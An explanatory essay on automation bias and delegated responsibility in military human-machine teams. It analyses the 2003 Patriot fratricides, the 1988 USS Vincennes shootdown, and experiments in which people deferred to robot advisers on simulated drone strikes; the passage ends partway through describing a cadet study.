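# Automation Bias and the Delegation of Responsibility to Machines in Military Human-Machine Teams

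## What automation bias and delegated responsibility mean

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output more than its accuracy warrants, even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists first studied it in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, and later work found it in medicine and other fields. Armed forces now use software to help find targets, write intelligence reports and plan operations, and a wrong output that nobody questions can lead them to kill the wrong people. A related problem is that when a soldier acts on a machine's advice, it is often unclear how much of the work, the decision and the blame the soldier has handed over.

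### Software that advises, people who decide

A decision-support system is software that gives information or recommendations to a person who formally makes the decision. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, sorts the military uses by what the software produces. Descriptive uses collect and display data from many sensors, such as by merging radar tracks onto one map. Predictive uses look for patterns in past data to estimate what will happen next. Prescriptive uses recommend what to do, such as by ranking buildings for attack. Militaries can use such software at any stage of the kill chain, the sequence from gathering intelligence through identifying and approving a target to striking it. The software can also draft a course of action, a plan option that states which forces do what, where, when and in what order.

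A human-machine team consists of people and automated systems that each do part of a shared task. On a patrol aircraft, software might pick out ship-like shapes on the radar while the crew works out which of them is a warship. British and American military planners tend to describe this as a division of labour in which people and machines each do what they are best at. Bode doubts that the division stays so neat. Giving a machine the work that people do badly creates weaknesses of its own, including the old problem that people are poor at staying vigilant.

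### Errors in both directions

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from a system, as when an analyst nominates a lorry for attack because the software labels it a rocket launcher, although the video shows a water tank on its back. An omission error is failing to notice or act on a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a sentry watches a silent alarm panel and misses a boat crossing the camera image next to it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) connects both errors to delegation, since the biased user leaves the system with more responsibility than its designers built it to handle.

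An early flight-simulator study by Mosier and colleagues (1992), described in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), gives an idea of the size of the effect. Pilots faced an engine fire, and an automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of them did so, even though their instruments showed otherwise. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake.

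The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a system's advice even though it is right or more reliable than one's own judgment. For example, a pilot might ignore a correct missile warning because the same receiver gave a false alarm the day before. In the aircraft identification tests in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), both West Point cadets and members of the public rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

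Calibrated trust lies between the two and means relying on a system as much as its accuracy on the task warrants. A crew that knows an image classifier is poor in the dark, for instance, would act quickly on its daytime labels but double-check its night-time ones. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), however, treats trust as related to reliance but separate from it, and the relationship is not linear. For example, a tired operator may follow a system he thinks is mediocre.

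### When a mistake counts as bias

A wrong decision made with a machine's help does not always involve automation bias. On Jovchevski and colleagues' account, automation bias requires that the operator had access to evidence against the machine's output, meaning that someone with the right training for the role, making a proper effort, could have recognised the conflict. An operator with too many tracks and too few seconds to check any of them does not meet that condition. The error comes from the workload, and so from whoever set it. This matters for the military cases because calling an error "automation bias" attributes it to the operator's thinking, which is sometimes not the cause.

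The same authors distinguish weak from strong automation bias by what the operator does with the evidence. In the weak form, the operator never looks at it, which the authors regard as a kind of negligence. In the strong form, the operator has seen the evidence, and may even have drawn the right conclusion from it, but defers to the machine anyway.

Experiments have produced something close to strong bias, although it sounds implausible. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 cases, the experts replaced their own estimate with the AI's. The switch improved the answer in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38, giving a bias rate of about 7% of all cases. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) explains that counting only the correct answers people abandon for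 wrong advice separates automation bias from ordinary error.

A sceptic could object that an expert who is unsure of her own estimate behaves rationally when she defers to the system. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that calibration depends on how well the system performs, regardless of the user's confidence. That seems right as a definition, and in the pathology data fewer than half of the switches made in deference to the system helped. But the definition is less useful to the expert at the moment of choice, because she cannot tell which of the 67 cases she is in.

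### How over-trust builds up

Automation bias starts with saving effort. Checking an output means finding other evidence and comparing it, and a person who simply accepts the output avoids that work. Mosier and colleagues (1998) defined the bias in terms of this substitution of automated cues for a search for information. People can make this substitution without thinking highly of the machine. In experiments by Skitka and colleagues (2000), belief in the superior judgment of computers was only weakly linked to commission errors. In their earlier work, where the contrary data was easy to see, the same belief strongly predicted compliance. Saving effort may therefore explain most of the cases in which people fail to look for other evidence, while belief in the computer's judgment may explain more of the cases in which they look and still defer.

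People often think highly of automation. Participants in a study by Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) expected an automated aid to perform much better than a human one before they had seen either at work. Their trust in the automated aid rose when they learned why it might err, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. Explaining a system's faults can therefore reassure people when it should make them more cautious.

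Experience with a system that is usually right can also lead people to over-rely on it, because checking it usually turns up nothing and their attention drifts to other work. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found this complacency where manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Later evidence from radiology and the reading of heart traces shows that people can over-rely on a system even when they have only one task. In a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, twenty-seven radiologists saw ten correct suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product, then forty more, of which twelve were wrong. On the wrong ones, inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% correct ratings to 19.8%, and very experienced readers fell from 82.3%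 to 45.5%. Every reader saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the study cannot show how much those suggestions contributed to the fall, but it does show that expertise protects only partially against over-reliance.

Time pressure and workload then reduce the checking that remains. Crews of air defence systems may have seconds to authorise fire, and Bode argues that nobody can critically assess a target in that time. Rosbach and colleagues, however, found in experiments that time pressure did not change how often automation bias occurred. It did make the consequences worse, in that experts who followed wrong advice in a hurry ended up further from the correct answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the literature as ambiguous and suggests that the effect depends on the task. The evidence therefore does not show that time pressure causes automation bias in general, although haste plainly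 removes the chance to catch a mistake.

Automation bias also tends to increase when an aid recommends a specific action instead of supporting the user's own analysis, and when it does not show a confidence level for each case. A system that recommends a building to strike therefore carries a greater risk of bias than one that displays sensor data.

### Why a better system can fail worse

These mechanisms lead to a paradox in which the more accurate a system is, the less its users check it and the more likely they are to accept its mistakes. Suppose a system identifies aircraft correctly with probability *a*, and its operator catches a share *c* of its mistakes. Out of *N* identifications, *N*(1 − *a*)(1 − *c*) errors go uncaught. Improving the system raises *a*, but if it also lowers *c*, the number of uncaught errors can rise or fall. The invented figures below show how.

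| Accuracy of the system | Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Share the operator catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 95% | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 99% | 10 | 10% | 9 |

Raising the machine's accuracy from 90% to 95% halves its mistakes but leaves the team worse off, because the share of mistakes the operator misses more than doubles, from 20% to 50%. At 99%, the team does better than at either lower level, but the operator misses nine out of ten of the machine's mistakes. Identifying which row describes a real unit requires data on the operator as well as the machine's accuracy.

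Measured effects also include both benefits and harms. Lyell and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, gave 120 final-year medical students a simulated prescribing system. Compared with no advice, correct computer advice cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect advice raised them by 86.6%. If both figures apply to equally difficult cases, the software reduces errors overall as long as it is right at least about 60% of the time. An organisation could therefore have good reason to adopt it and still see its staff do far worse than unaided people whenever it failed. Human-factors slides from NASA state the general rule that a higher degree of automation increases both the benefits when it works and the problems when it fails. The slides propose making automation transparent so that operators keep track of the situation and can take over.

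### How firm the evidence is for AI tools

Much of the classic research used automation that involved no AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, concludes that automation bias persists with AI tools, including those used in medical diagnosis, and that evidence for generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. In one study it cites, a chatbot used as a writing aid shifted writers' own opinions toward the ones it suggested. According to the report, the strength and duration of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

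The task affects how much people rely on a machine. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, from the Australian Army Research Centre, describes shoot-or-don't-shoot simulations from 2024 in which AI that labelled the scene made little difference in simple situations where participants trusted their own eyes. People rely on a machine more when they cannot easily see for themselves, as in much of modern targeting.

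Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed annotations suggested by AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. A targeting screen that requires one click to approve a recommendation but a written justification to reject it would similarly discourage an officer from rejecting a wrong one.

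Making people answer for their decisions is one of the standard proposals for countering automation bias, but its effect depends on what they have to answer for. Jovchevski and colleagues mention physicians in the United States who risk their reputation, and even their licence, if they prescribe against the output of a system called NarxCare. This kind of accountability pushes people to follow the machine. None of this evidence comes from combat. The bias is well established, but its rate in a wartime headquarters is largely unknown because researchers have little access to data on how people use AI systems in real work, and few long-term studies exist.

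### Handing over the task, the authority and the blame

A person who works with a machine may hand over to it the task, the authority to decide, or the sense of being responsible for the result, and may hand over any one of these without the others.

Aircraft carrier launches are a clear example of delegating a task without delegating responsibility for it. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the climb angle better than they can and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilot monitors the launch and remains responsible for the aircraft. This heavy reliance is not automation bias, because the computer's better performance justifies it.

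Authority depends on who can start or stop an action. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before the system or the force carries it out. With a human *on* the loop, the system detects targets and fires on them by itself, while a person supervises and may have only a short time to veto. If the operator does nothing, the first system holds its fire and the second one shoots. A biased approver is therefore most likely to make commission errors, whereas a biased supervisor fails to stop things he should have stopped. People can also lose authority in practice while formally keeping it. An officer who approves every recommendation without reading it is still formally in the loop, but Bode warns that such a person may be there only for show.

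People can feel less responsible for a decision even when they still make it themselves. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), military cadets played drone operators and chose whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk to bystanders. They reported less responsibility when an AI advised them, whether its advice was aggressive or cautious. However, such reports may not match how people experience their part in an action. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an online artificial partner*, found that an artificial partner lowered people's stated sense of control but raised an indirect measure of it.

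People may also give up responsibility on purpose. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants who split money with someone else gave away less when they involved an AI in the choice, and those who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it. Canadian judges and lawyers had a similar motive in a survey that Jovchevski and colleagues cite. Many did not think software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending was particularly reliable, but preferred to use it because it lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Automation bias, by contrast, is usually unintentional and involves too much trust. An observer would see a person agreeing with a machine in both cases, but calibrating trust better would not help with an officer who uses the software because he wants protection from blame.

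People who feel less answerable for a decision are still accountable for it. Military commanders have always delegated authority to subordinates and still answered to their superiors for the outcome. With machines this can be unfair, because the person nearest the decision may be blamed for a process they barely controlled. Bode uses Madeleine Clare Elish's term for this position, the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. The opposite danger is a responsibility gap, in which harm is done through a machine and no person can fairly be held responsible.

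## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the USS Vincennes in 1988

Most experiments on automation bias took place in simulators and clinics. But air defence crews have worked for decades with computers that can pick a target and fire on it, and official inquiries have examined some of the crews' worst mistakes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried a similar naval system called Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, present the Patriot cases as bias towards the machine and the Vincennes case as bias against it. The official records fit their description of the Patriot cases fairly well, but fit their description of the Vincennes case badly.

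### How a Patriot battery comes to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. Its computer follows each object in the air as a "track" and classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and so would be heading for the battery itself. Hawley (2017), a psychologist who worked with Army air defence for more than 35 years, describes the system's two operating modes in *Patriot Wars*. The semi-automatic mode keeps a human in the loop, while in the automatic mode the operator is on the loop and can only veto the system's actions.

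The contractor adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where firing at the wrong target mattered much less than missing a warhead. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft of all kinds, and when the Army fielded it in 1984, crews had guidance not to use the automatic mode. The Army changed its position after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles and had close calls with friendly aircraft but shot none down. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, automatic engagement was the default in official guidance because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide.

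### The Tornado

In Iraq the Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could fire on anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait had just begun to descend. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched. The missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

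Almost none of the safeguards that could have corrected the symbol were working. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery did not have the codes loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered missiles from all over the world instead of only those Iraq was known to have, and they were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.

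The crew could still have waited a little, and the inquiry concluded that the system would probably then have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had taught them little about false alarms. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement.

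Accounts differ on how long Patriot crews had to act. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, gives operators ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. This figure and the inquiry's may measure different things, since operators veto engagements in automatic mode, and the inquiry says the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado launched the missile themselves. Kahn and colleagues also write that in some of the incidents a person confirmed the engagement in semi-automatic mode. If this crew was using semi-automatic mode, the Tornado would have survived had they done nothing.

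Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, attributes the shootdowns partly to automation bias but warns against putting too much of the blame on the operators. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the training did not account for this. The Tornado shootdown is a doubtful case under the stricter definition of Jovchevski and colleagues, which requires contrary evidence within the operator's reach. The crew had a minute to decide, with only a symbol and a missing reply to go on. They accepted the machine's label without question, as the Army had taught them to, and it is hard to name anything on their screens that would have shown it was wrong.

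### The F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and hit it with a missile, but nobody was hurt. By then, commanders had ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. The batteries stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until a launcher was returned to ready.

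On 2 April this standby rule contributed to the next shootdown. The system reported a ballistic missile, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to be made ready. By Hawley's account he meant only to prepare. He either did not know or did not remember that the batteries under him were in automatic mode, which meant that under the standby rule his order was in effect the decision to fire. The first available launcher fired, and its missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

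Accounts differ on what the radar had detected. According to Central Command, as cited in a news report in the AI Incident Database, the battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and headquarters then designated its path as a missile track. Hawley writes that radar interference created a track where there was no object. The interceptor, which carries its own seeker, searched for a missile and found the F/A-18. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, explains that radar pulses could produce such false missile tracks when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft.

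An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this a judgment made in hindsight. The Air Force, which controlled air defence in the theatre, then withdrew the batteries' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence.

### Why a small error rate makes most alarms false

Nearly everything in the sky was friendly, a fact that every Patriot crew could have used. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Department of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in the 30 days of the campaign and nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged, a ratio it rounded to 4,000 to one.

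Suppose the system recognises all nine missiles and each friendly sortie has a probability *f* of looking like a missile at some point. The expected number of false alarms is 41,000*f*, and the share of all alarms that are false is 41,000*f* / (41,000*f* + 9). The error rates below are illustrative, except the first, which matches the number of friendly aircraft that Patriot hit, two.

| Chance that a friendly sortie triggers an alarm | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
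|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 98% |

False alarms outnumber true ones once the error rate exceeds about 1 in 4,600. Even if a system classified 99.9% of friendly sorties correctly, four out of five of its missile alarms would still be wrong. In the real campaign, a smaller share of engagements was wrong. Hawley counts eleven engagements by US batteries, two of them against friendly aircraft, which gives the 18% in the first row. There must have been at least as many misclassifications as wrong shots, and probably more, because pilots complained that Patriot radars often locked on to them.

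Counting sorties also understates the number of chances for error. If each of the roughly 60 deployed batteries had observed all 41,000 sorties, there would have been about 2.5 million observations of friendly aircraft. No battery saw the whole theatre, so the true figure is lower, but the Defense Science Board also put the possible observations in the millions. With that many observations, even a one-in-a-million failure will probably happen.

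A missing IFF reply is weaker evidence of a missile than it seems. If one friendly sortie in a hundred failed to answer, there would be 410 silent friendly sorties and nine silent missiles, so silence alone would indicate a missile about 2% of the time. The one-in-a-hundred rate is invented, though the Board found that the encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly. The record for anti-radiation missiles is worse. Of the eleven US engagements, nine hit real ballistic missiles and one hit the F/A-18, which had been mistaken for a ballistic missile. The other was against the Tornado, the only target that a US battery engaged as an anti-radiation missile.

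The automatic mode may still suit some wars. With 900 incoming missiles instead of nine, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would make only about 4% of alarms false, and the Board accepted that heavy missile attacks require a largely automatic system. A high share of false alarms also does not settle whether to fire, since coalition commanders feared chemical warheads and one missed missile could have killed many people. But how much crews should trust an alarm depends on what else is flying, and the Army had taught them to trust the software in general, so they had no reason to adjust their trust to the conditions.

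### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) puts the time from first detection to the decision to fire at seven minutes and five seconds. The captain, Will Rogers, learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he made that decision, but he effectively had less than a minute to decide.

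The Vincennes crew labeled the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile" by default. An operator then read an IFF code on his console that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and entered the track as an F-14. The Airbus had sent no such code. The operator had set his equipment to listen at the distance of the airport, and the setting did not move with the aircraft, so he may have picked up a military plane on the ground. The code appeared only once. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else disputed the label.

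The airliner did not answer repeated radio warnings. When it was 20 miles away, Rogers turned down a request to fire from his chief air defence adviser. At 12 to 15 miles, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was losing height, and grew more agitated with each report until he was yelling, although his own console showed it climbing. The adviser passed the report to Rogers without checking the readout in front of him, and Rogers decided to fire within about half a minute of the first report. Two missiles killed all 290 people on board.

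### Did the crew reject the machine or misread it?

*What is Human in Judgment?*, whose experiments measured how often people reject correct advice, uses the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion. In this reading, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. Kahn and colleagues give much the same account.

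The official record contradicts the claim that the Vincennes crew rejected a correct identification from Aegis. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the investigation and confirmed that the sensor data were accurate. But he added that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that people had to decide that. A crew member had typed the F-14 label into the computer, and General George Crist of Central Command wrote that this entry gave the crew a "positive, authoritative identification". The crew failed to use two pieces of correct information, the aircraft's altitude and the fact that the military code never reappeared.

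Even there, "reject" may be the wrong word, because the air defence adviser never looked at the console and so never weighed it against what his colleague said. He trusted people too much, telling investigators of the men reporting to him that "I had no reason to doubt them". The F-14 label began when an operator believed a reading on a machine without checking where it came from, which is closer to automation bias than to its opposite.

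Critics of the interface place the fault earlier, in its design. Cummings, who also argues that such interfaces can distance operators from killing, notes that the display did not show altitude's rate of change. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, a controller had to compare readings from different moments, in his head or on a scratch pad, during a battle. The ship's large shared screens could not show altitude in real time. Ding reports that Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, fought for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s and lost. By Jaffe's account, the Navy reviewed the written software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. After the shootdown, Crowe recommended that engineers consider adding an "ascending" or "descending" label to the large screens.

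The crew members who wrongly reported that the airliner was descending may have been given another plane's altitude. Aegis gave each aircraft a track number, and according to a reconstruction that Ding describes, the system may have automatically changed the airliner's number from 4474 to 4131 to match one entered by another ship, then assigned 4474 to a US Navy aircraft landing on a distant carrier. A crew member who asked for the altitude of 4474 would have received the Navy aircraft's falling altitude. If so, the men who reported a descent were trusting the system's data. The Navy's investigators preferred to explain the error as "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people who expect an attack unconsciously discard data that do not fit it. Later critics have disputed this and blame information overload and clumsy displays.

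The display explains the petty officer's error better than the adviser's. Crist thought a quick glance at the adviser's console would have shown the altitude increasing, and a better display would not have helped him if he did not look at it. It is also uncertain how much the altitude mattered. Crist wrote that the last report of a descent may have been pivotal, but Crowe doubted it would have settled the issue, because an unidentified aircraft was still closing on a ship in combat and not answering. If Crowe was right, a better display might not have changed the outcome.

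### What the Army-Navy comparison can explain

Kahn and colleagues compare the Army and the Navy because their systems, Patriot and Aegis, are so alike. In both, operators can identify tracks by hand or let the computer do it, and can let the computer recommend targets or fire by itself unless someone stops it. But the services used them differently. The Army made automatic engagement the default and trained its crews through what a board of inquiry called "rote drills". The Navy had several qualified officers and sailors help identify each track, which they could do by hand even when Aegis was in an autonomous mode. Its training material warned that IFF equipment could malfunction and assigned responsibility to the people on watch.

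This explains much of the Tornado case, where the crew did what the Army's doctrine and training encouraged, but much less of the Vincennes case. The Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it is weak evidence of what the crew had learned in 1988. The Navy may also have written the manual's warnings with the airliner in mind. Under the same manual, crews must assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and the correct IFF reply does not come, so a sailor who distrusts his equipment can still shoot down an airliner by following that rule.

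The Navy's larger team was also less of a safeguard than it appears. Three other watchstanders supported the report of a descent, but the investigation could not establish that they had reached that conclusion independently. Rogers had moved his best air defence officer to sit beside him, and that officer's replacement was inexperienced and had qualified only through on-the-job training. Crist concluded that this removed a double check on the reports. Similarly, Hawley found that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key Patriot positions.

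Ding offers a rival explanation for both cases. The Pentagon bought Patriot and Aegis through a "waterfall" process, in which contractors settle the requirements first and operators try the product only near the end, when changes are expensive. He argues that even experienced Patriot crews would have had too little time and information to overrule the system. His account explains why known faults stayed in the machines, but a flaw shared by every ship or battery of a type cannot by itself explain why one crew fired when others did not.

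The services also faced different threats, and Kahn and colleagues give no error rates for either service, so the comparison rests on a few disasters. The Army's own history may be a better test of how much organisation matters. The Army kept the same basic choice of modes from 1984 onwards, but it first told crews to avoid the automatic mode and later made it the default. The shootdowns happened under the later policy. However, the 2003 campaign was also far more crowded with friendly aircraft than the setting in which the automatic mode originated, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of policy either.

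After 2003 the Army added oversight to the firing decision and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that training had not become much longer and that operators still made similar errors in tests when events did not follow the script. He had also come to doubt that any amount of training prepares people to watch a nearly autonomous system for hours and then correct it within a minute.

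## Robot advisers in a simulated drone strike and a military field exercise

Because the shootdowns of 1988 and 2003 each had several causes, the influence of a machine's label is easier to isolate in experiments, where researchers can change only the advice and hold everything else constant. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had students and online volunteers decide on simulated drone strikes with a robot partner. When the robot disagreed with them, participants usually dropped their own judgment, although its advice was worthless. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) found that military cadets followed a robot's moral advice about as often as a person's, and that nearly all who had followed it changed their answer again when the advice changed.

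### A drone strike with a robot that guessed

Participants in the 2024 experiments played the operator of an armed drone that flew itself to twelve destinations. At every destination, they saw eight grey aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Four were marked with a tick for enemy fighters and four with a tilde for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant said which symbol it had been marked with and how confident they were. A robot adviser gave its assessment, and the participant answered both questions again before choosing whether to fire a missile or leave.

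To make participants take the simulation seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They told participants that sparing an enemy would also get civilians killed, so never firing was not a safe choice. The robot introduced itself as able to process such images but fallible, and told participants that the decision was theirs. It did not actually process any images. It agreed with the participant's first answer on six of the twelve trials and contradicted it on the other six, in a fixed order unrelated to who was right. Participants never learned whether their answers were correct, so they could not tell how often the robot was right.

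| | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 US adults online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions to fire or leave that went against the first answer, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

Holbrook and colleagues summarize the loss of accuracy as about 20%. The losses were 18.3 and 23.7 percentage points, and they apply only to the half of the trials on which the robot disagreed. When the robot agreed, almost everyone kept their answer, so the loss over the whole task was closer to 9 and 12 points.

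Online participants whom the robot contradicted ended up right less often than if they had tossed a coin. This is possible because, if someone is right 65% of the time, a robot that contradicts them at random is right in only 35% of those disagreements.

The participants were unsure at first, with an average confidence of about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. Their confidence rose by 16 points when the robot agreed with them and fell by 8 to 9 points when they kept their answer despite its disagreement. Those who kept their answer had started out more confident than those who switched (66 against 49 among the students). The students who switched were no more confident afterwards than before, so many of them seem to have followed the robot without being convinced.

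People were also less willing to reverse a judgment that a building held civilian allies than one that it held enemies. The gap appeared in both experiments and was larger in the decision to fire than in the identification. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice to do harm more than bad advice to hold back. That resistance would partly protect civilians, though the pictures of children and strike damage that participants had seen beforehand may have strengthened it.

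### Was it unreasonable to give way?

Suppose a person is right with probability *p* and an independent adviser with probability *q*. When they disagree, the adviser is right with probability *q*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)], which is more than one half whenever *q* is larger than *p*, so it makes sense to defer to an adviser one believes to be better. The online participants believed the robot was better, rating its ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9, and those who reported a larger gap deferred more often.

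The students' initial answers were right 72% of the time (*p* = 72%), so an adviser with 90% accuracy would be right in 78% of disagreements. Students who changed their answers in only 58% of those cases would be rejecting good advice too often. The same behaviour therefore counts as over-trust when the robot's advice is random, but could count as algorithm aversion when the robot is accurate. The experiments establish that people relied heavily on a machine whose accuracy they had no way of knowing.

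Holbrook and colleagues remark that participants might have inferred that the robot was faulty, since it disagreed with them half the time, but twelve trials were too few to show this. If a person is right with probability *p* and an adviser with probability *q*, their expected rate of agreement is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). For a person who is right 72% of the time and an adviser who is right 90% of the time, that is 68%, or about eight trials in twelve. The robot agreed on six, but an adviser with 90% accuracy would agree on six or fewer about one time in six by chance.

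Watching a machine at work may not be enough to judge it well either. *Who is controlling whom?* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people watched the start of a simulated moon landing and predicted whether it would succeed. They were right 68% of the time about human pilots and 58% about an AI, and did not notice that they were worse at judging the AI.

The 2024 experiments had no human adviser for comparison. People also change uncertain answers when another person contradicts them, so the results cannot show that participants deferred *because* the adviser was a machine. The link between deference and the robot's perceived ability suggests, though, that they were not merely being polite.

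### How much a human-like machine adds

Holbrook and colleagues expected people to trust a more human-like robot more, but found only a small effect. In the laboratory, half the students sat two metres from a life-size humanoid with a moving face and arms, while the others saw the same robot projected on a screen. This made no difference to how often they reversed their decisions when the robot disagreed. Online, participants reversed in 67.9% of disagreements with an animated version of the humanoid and 68.9% with a machine that spoke in the same way but had no human shape. With a third version, which did not react to the participant and showed its verdict in a text box, they reversed in 65.1%. Most military software looks more like the text box than the humanoid.

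Later work from the same laboratory suggests that human likeness had a larger effect than in the drone task. UC Merced's *How I AI*, a profile of Holbrook's group, describes virtual-reality simulations of fires and shootings in which people were significantly more likely to follow humanoid robots than mechanical-looking ones. Holbrook now recommends that designers avoid making robots too human-like in some settings. The profile gives no figures for the difference, so it is hard to say whether the danger of the scene, the robot's behaviour or something else made human likeness matter more.

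A machine's rank may also affect how much people trust and blame it. Gall and Stanton (2024), in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, had 31 people guide aircraft past a danger zone with AI teammates that wore one, two or three stars, while the participants held two. All the teammates made errors at the same rate. People trusted human-like subordinates more, and took more of the blame themselves when teams with them failed. The researchers had predicted that people would accept more advice from a human-like superior, as soldiers might from a senior officer.

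Johnson (2024) expresses a common worry in *Is there a Human in the Machine?*, arguing that soldiers who see human qualities in a machine may become complacent, use it as a scapegoat when things go wrong, and come to treat it as a moral authority instead of a tool. By contrast, Gall and Stanton's participants did the opposite of scapegoating, at least with a junior teammate, although the study was small and used a game. Human-like behaviour can also reduce trust in a machine. In an experiment reported by George Mason University, declining trust in an expressive robot that had broken social expectations was associated with less willingness to follow its recommendations.

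### Cadets and an adviser with a moral opinion

Tossell and colleagues tested something close to Johnson's last worry, about moral authority. They studied 62 US military cadets, with an average age of 19, during a three-month course in strategic studies. The cadets ran simulated operations in a command centre with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence, validate targets and analyse threats. The assistant was a robot with an animated face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

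At the end, each cadet faced a written dilemma about a war, with five options. One option saved all the civilians but killed all the soldiers, about six million people, while another saved all the soldiers but killed all the civilians, about four million people. The other three were compromises. The cadets first chose alone. Their assistant then recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians, and they chose again. Finally, the same assistant recommended that they minimise civilian deaths instead, and they chose a third time.

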